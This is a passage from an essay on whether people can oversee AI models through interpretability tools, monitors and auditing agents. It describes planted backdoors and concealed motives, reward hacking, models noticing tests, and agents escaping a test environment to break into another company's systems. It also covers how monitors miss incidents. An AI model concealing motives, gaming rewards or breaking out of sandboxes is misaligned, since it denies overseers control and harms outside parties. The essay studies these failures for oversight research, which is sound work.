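At 0.6 to 0.8 variance explained, an NLA loses between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation at its layer. The missing part could be unimportant to a reviewer, since Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the part of an activation that their lens can read are mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. But the reconstruction loss weights information by how much it helps to rebuild the activation, while an overseer cares how much it reveals about the model. Leaving out a direction that carried a thousandth of the variance would lower the score from 0.7 to 0.699, whether the direction marked a comma or an intention to deceive.

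Guda's measurements and the experiments with the Jacobian lens both showed that weak directions can have strong effects. Bazzani and Mossing also saw useful information disappear from descriptions during training. They tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method when the model solved a maths problem without writing out its working. The descriptions did better on this test for roughly the first 100 steps of training and then got worse, while reconstruction kept improving. Clues to when a book was written faded from the descriptions in the same way.

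A description may earn no reward even when it is true and narrows down the possibilities. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but the reconstructor has to make a single guess. East and west average to zero, so its expected error is the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues replaced the single guess with a model of the range of activations that fit a description. On three models, this kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims.

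A description may omit information that is in a different layer from the one it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA applied to a layer just before the midpoint mentioned this motive, but those from an NLA applied two-thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing gave the describer 28 layers at once, which made it better at detecting concepts that were clearest in early layers.

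Other information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. A describer that starts as a copy of the model could be unable to state it too. An overseer therefore can't rule out a concerning plan just because no description mentions one, even if the variance explained is high.

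### Twenty-six hours for one layer

A single description is short enough to read, but an NLA writes one for every activation. A description of 500 tokens is about 375 words, which takes a minute and a half at a normal 240 words a minute. For one layer of a 1,000-token transcript, that comes to

1,000 × 94 seconds ≈ 26 hours.

The transcript takes about three minutes to read. If each of the 80 layers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had an NLA, reading all the descriptions would take a person a full working year.

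Checking whether a claim recurs across ten tokens takes a quarter of an hour of reading. People can skip most of the descriptions, but they may miss relevant ones. To study whether models notice tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. In the blackmail test, the sampled descriptions showed fewer signs of awareness than the model's own words, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response and the sample often missed it. Describing every token takes a lot of computation even when nobody reads the results, and the researchers consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

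Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With 64 tokens in each group, a 1,000-token transcript needs only 16 descriptions, which take 25 minutes to read. Averaging helped to find places where a model had made up a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, and it worked best when the group was no longer than the passage. It made it harder to find a word the model was hiding, which showed up mainly at a single token. The best group size therefore depends on how many tokens the signal spans, which someone looking for an unknown problem won't know in advance.

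## Can people oversee models whose internals they cannot read in full?

A description of one layer's activity on a 1,000-token transcript takes about 26 hours to read, so nobody will oversee a model by reading everything inside it. People might still be able to oversee models if researchers found an explanation of the whole network short enough to learn, or if they used machines to search the internals and pick out what mattered.

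### Could one explanation cover the whole network?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt it. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with might be a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead.

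No one could read a one-terabyte model in full, because taking in its 8 trillion bits at 10 bits per second would take about 25,000 years. But an explanation of a model doesn't have to include everything the model stores. Some of the weights store facts, such as the capitals of countries, and you can understand how a model looks up a capital without learning every capital. An explanation can also be much longer than a paragraph if its parts make sense separately. Lawyers, for example, look up the sections of the tax code that apply to a case and don't hold the whole code in mind.

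The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a network can be divided into sections like these. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it can't. They compare a network to the weather, which has countless parts with weak, nonlinear connections, and point out that meteorologists don't try to predict the weather by following single molecules. If they are right, what any one part of a network does depends on many others, and people already fail when they have to relate five variables at once.

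The opposite assumption, that networks have a structure people can understand, is common, and a recent paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, named it "explanatory optimism". Some of the best evidence for it comes from experiments like the Texas-to-California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success would be surprising if every part of the network depended on every other part. But attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of prompts, so the evidence supports optimism about some computations, not about the whole network.

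Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses edge cases, the unusual situations where a model is most likely to do something dangerous. This objection is harder to answer. A rule that correctly predicted a model's behaviour in 99.99% of a million conversations would be wrong in 100 of them, and those could be the 100 that an overseer most needed to know about. The best reply is probably that software could run the rule alongside the model and report every conversation where the two disagreed. The rule would then be useful even where it failed, but only because the software was checking it against everything the model did.

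Hendrycks and Hiscott's last argument is about the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons did the task less well when its format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion is now hard to defend, since developers use interpretability to investigate faults in commercial models. But they also recommended studying patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the underlying mechanism, as several methods now in use do.

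### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. It now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and suit its skills, and it measures progress by experiment. One reason they gave is that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, in which large models work through long tasks in complicated environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

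Anthropic's team followed a year later. For most of its history, the team had tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how they produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and other work is more urgent. When a model breaks into a real computer system, for example, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that written reasoning is becoming less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

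The two teams had invested more in full understanding than almost anyone, so their decisions are good evidence that it won't arrive in time to help people oversee the models they are using now. Neither announcement shows that a complete explanation is impossible, because a team that needs results in 18 months should drop a 20-year project even if the project is certain to succeed.

### Some questions are hard for machines too

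The obstacles discussed so far come from the limits of human readers, but some questions about a network would remain hard even for a reader with unlimited attention and memory.

A researcher may want to find the smallest part of a network that can produce a certain answer by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of language models. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed. The problem is to determine whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input.

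Adolfi and colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard. In other words, a fast method that always answered it would also give fast methods for a huge class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. The proof turns a puzzle about friendship into a network. Given a group of people, are there k of them who all know each other? Build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. With the right weights, the network has a sufficient circuit of

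k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons exactly when those k people exist. For four people, that is 4 neurons for the people, 6 for the pairs and 2 extra, or 12 in all. Anyone who could always find small circuits quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that for large groups.

Trying every possibility would take too long even for small networks. There are about 7.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 300, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 240 trillion years. The theorem is stronger than this calculation because it applies to every method, whether people or machines use it.

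A second paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), extended the results to many other questions about circuits. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally help. For many of these questions, accepting an approximate answer or a method that occasionally fails doesn't help either.

These results, however, are about the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, such as those built to encode a puzzle, but training might never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues reply that, on real networks, existing methods already often find different circuits for the same behaviour or circuits that don't really reproduce it. That fits the theory, but it could also be because the methods are poor.

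Some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. A researcher can look for a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, rather than the smallest sufficient circuit. To find one, the researcher deletes neurons in any order until the output changes, then restores the last one deleted. For a network of 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 tests. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, which makes it a worse explanation than the smallest circuit, but it identifies a place where an intervention would change the behaviour.

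Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. If a machine proposes a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons for one input, a researcher can confirm it by running those 12 neurons. Confirming that no smaller circuit exists, or that this one works on every possible input, is much harder. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check by themselves, hope to use this difference by having machines search for answers and people check them.

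### Letting machines do the reading

Developers already divide the work roughly this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own use of its models. The system has four automated layers: probes on activations, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond after the fourth layer.

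A probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation directly. It computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights that training has chosen, and b is a fixed number. If the score is above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 70 billion to process the token in the first place. A probe can therefore read every token for almost nothing. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to write up to 500 tokens using a model as large as the original, so it costs hundreds of times as much as the computation it describes.

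Probes detect only what they were trained to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. It also describes probes that detect this signal as the model runs. Whether the signal amounts to "knowing" is debatable, but a probe can work as an alarm as long as the signal accompanies cheating. The probe's output doesn't show why the signal appeared, so somebody still has to look at what the model did.

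Tools that turn internal activity into text can give the person who responds to an alarm more information. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If something else checks each alarm, their false claims matter less in this role than the cases they miss, because nobody looks further when a monitor reports nothing.

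Other monitors use the text of the conversation, not the model's activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives its reason in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

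Overseers have little choice but to use machines, because there is too much material for people to read. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about 770 working years to review those.

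### A million transcripts a day

People still have to deal with the alarms. Suppose a developer's models produce a million transcripts a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. The number of alarms is

100 × 0.9 + 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 90 + 1,000 = 1,090.

Only about 8% of the monitor's alarms are real, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of harmless transcripts, because harmless transcripts are far more common than bad ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 182 hours, a full day's work for 23 people. Reading every transcript would take nearly 21,000 people. The monitor avoids most of that work, but it misses ten bad transcripts a day.

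The false-alarm rate affects the workload far more than the catch rate. Catching every bad transcript would add only ten alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1% would produce about ten times as many alarms as now, and reviewing them would take around 210 people. A priority score like the one in Zhang and colleagues' system is therefore useful when reviewers don't have time to read everything.

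Each additional automated monitor shortens the queue for human reviewers but also discards some of the real cases that earlier monitors caught. If a second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms and throws out 90% of the false ones, people review 81 real alarms and 100 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are then real, and the review takes 30 hours instead of 182. However, nine more real cases are missed, for a total of 19.

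Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the developer uses one monitor and each reviewer judges 95% of alarms correctly. The reviewers will confirm about 86 of the 90 real alarms, but also about 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so more than a third of the cases they confirm will be wrong. A second person could recheck the confirmed cases in about 23 hours. The recheck would remove most of the errors if the two people make different mistakes, but far fewer if they read the same misleading description.

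The ten missed transcripts are the hardest part because they are hidden among nearly 999,000 that raised no alarm. Reading 1,000 of those at random takes 167 hours and gives people about a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. Random samples can show that a monitor is failing badly, but not that it is missing a few rare cases. Reviewers would do better to read transcripts that scored just below the threshold or on which two monitors disagree, although neither method will find a kind of problem that no monitor responds to.

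### What auditing agents find

Monitoring means looking for bad transcripts, while auditing means trying to find out what is wrong with a model and why. Agents are starting to do audits as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with auditing, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

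The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the model, read sparse autoencoder features or NLA descriptions, and search the model's training data. To win, it had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and show in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA started as a copy of the model, which had been trained on the invented documents, but the NLA's own training did not include them.

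NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because the agents looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with only those documents did better than agents with all the training data, which tended to spend their time searching data from later stages of training. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found, so they mainly helped agents explain behaviours they had already noticed.

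The advantage over agents without NLAs is large, but the researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had located the planted motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model could easily choose a layer whose descriptions omit the motive. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems fair, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it probably helped the NLA agents most.

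A developer can run an agent many times. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, ten runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. But a person then has to work out which of the ten reports to believe, when most of them are wrong. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found the planted objective. The human and agent success rates aren't comparable, because people and agents worked under such different conditions.

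*AuditBench* covers many more models: 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. When it talked to the model in the ordinary way, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

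The most useful tools did not use the model's internals. One had a second model write many different opening passages for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easier models trained on documents about their planted behaviour, but made little difference on models trained on examples of that behaviour. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any of the models.

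Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It ran them too rarely, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so stronger agents may use the evidence somewhat better. The scoring is generous, since a person who received the agent's ten guesses would have to test each one.

### Who checks the reader?

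If people rely on a machine's reading of a model, they need a reason to trust it. A second machine could check the first, but it would need checking too. Even the 78% for self-assessment measures agreement with another language model, so self-assessment largely reproduces that model's judgements, but both could be wrong. The need for further checks ends only when people know the answer in some other way.

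Developers can test a monitor by planting flaws for it to find. If a developer inserts 100 bad transcripts and the monitor catches 90, its true catch rate for similar transcripts is probably between 82% and 95%. That estimate may not hold for other kinds of flaws. In *AuditBench*, the agent's best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but far less often on models that had learned the same behaviour from examples. Testing only the models trained on documents would have made the agent look excellent, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw real flaws resemble.

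Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could be checked against four known incidents. It found all four and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

A causal test checks a reading of a model's internals by altering those internals and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the model's activation to match, odd answers became more common. A random change to the activation had less effect. The edit didn't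 mention odd numbers, so this is decent evidence that the descriptions had captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

A different kind of evidence can also confirm a reading. An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed this to champagne. The NLA descriptions led them to guess that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language. They then looked and found such examples, which anyone can read without trusting the NLA.

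Two monitors can even give an estimate of what both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one monitor finds 90 bad transcripts, another finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second monitor has found 72 of the first one's 90, or 80%. If it finds the same share of all bad transcripts, the total is

80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

If one monitor finds 90 bad transcripts, another finds 80, and 72 of these are the same, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. Together the monitors have found 98, so about two are missing. The estimate is reliable only if the monitors fail independently. If they tend to miss the same cases, the overlap might be 78 instead of 72. They would then have found 92 transcripts, and the estimated total would also be about 92, so the estimate would leave out the other eight. Probes, sparse autoencoders and NLAs all read the same activations, so agreement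 among them is weaker evidence than agreement between an NLA and a file of training data.

Human spot checks are the simplest test, but they have to match how people will use the result. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude suspected a test, they counted a transcript if the grading model found suspicion in any of its 50 sampled descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%. Even with that level of agreement, a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of all descriptions would put at least one false flag on about 78% of innocent transcripts. The grading model flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, so its false flags must be much rarer than that on ordinary material. This second check was more informative because it tested whole transcripts.

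### From an alarm to an assurance

How much people need to check a reading of a model's internals depends on what they will do with it. When a monitor raises an alarm, a person only has to decide whether to look further. They don't need to know how the monitor works, and a wrong alarm wastes ten minutes. Even a monitor whose descriptions are full of invented details can be useful if it is right often enough about where to look.

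Judging what a model did, and why, takes much more than raising an alarm. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A simple program could raise an alarm by comparing the two numbers, but it couldn't determine whether the model was being deceptive.

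The NLA's descriptions did mention deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and gave this more weight than the tool's result. This explains where the answer came from but not why the model left out the 492, which a charge of deception would depend on. Someone who had to decide whether the model was being deceptive would want to compare rival explanations and run more experiments.

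Investigators sometimes can't test claims about what caused a model's behaviour because they don't have access to the model. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI. Henry notes that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and written reasoning but no access to the main model involved, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations.

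Showing that a model is safe is harder still, because it means ruling out problems that nobody has found. Suppose people spend 500 hours reading 3,000 random transcripts and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one transcript in 1,000 is bad. If the model produces a million transcripts a day, up to about 1,000 of them could still be bad. They also learn nothing about situations that haven't come up yet.

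Developers therefore support such claims with arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. The evidence for this includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an assessment of the current models. Other claims are about limiting the harm if a model is misaligned anyway, through measures such as monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Another is that the company has considered the right threats, which reading activations could not establish.

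A person can examine these claims one at a time, but they depend on one another. For example, if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, the assessment of their behaviour is weaker evidence, and the argument depends more on the measures for limiting harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but again raises the question of who checks the model doing the review.

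monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring. These include that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a model acting outside its developer's control, and that people have good reason to trust them. Testing detection takes realistic staged incidents, and testing trust leads back to the regress. Coverage is the easiest for a person to check, because it takes only a list of where the models run and where the monitors run. It can also matter as much as anything inside the model. By OpenAI's own account, which Henry quotes, its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running.
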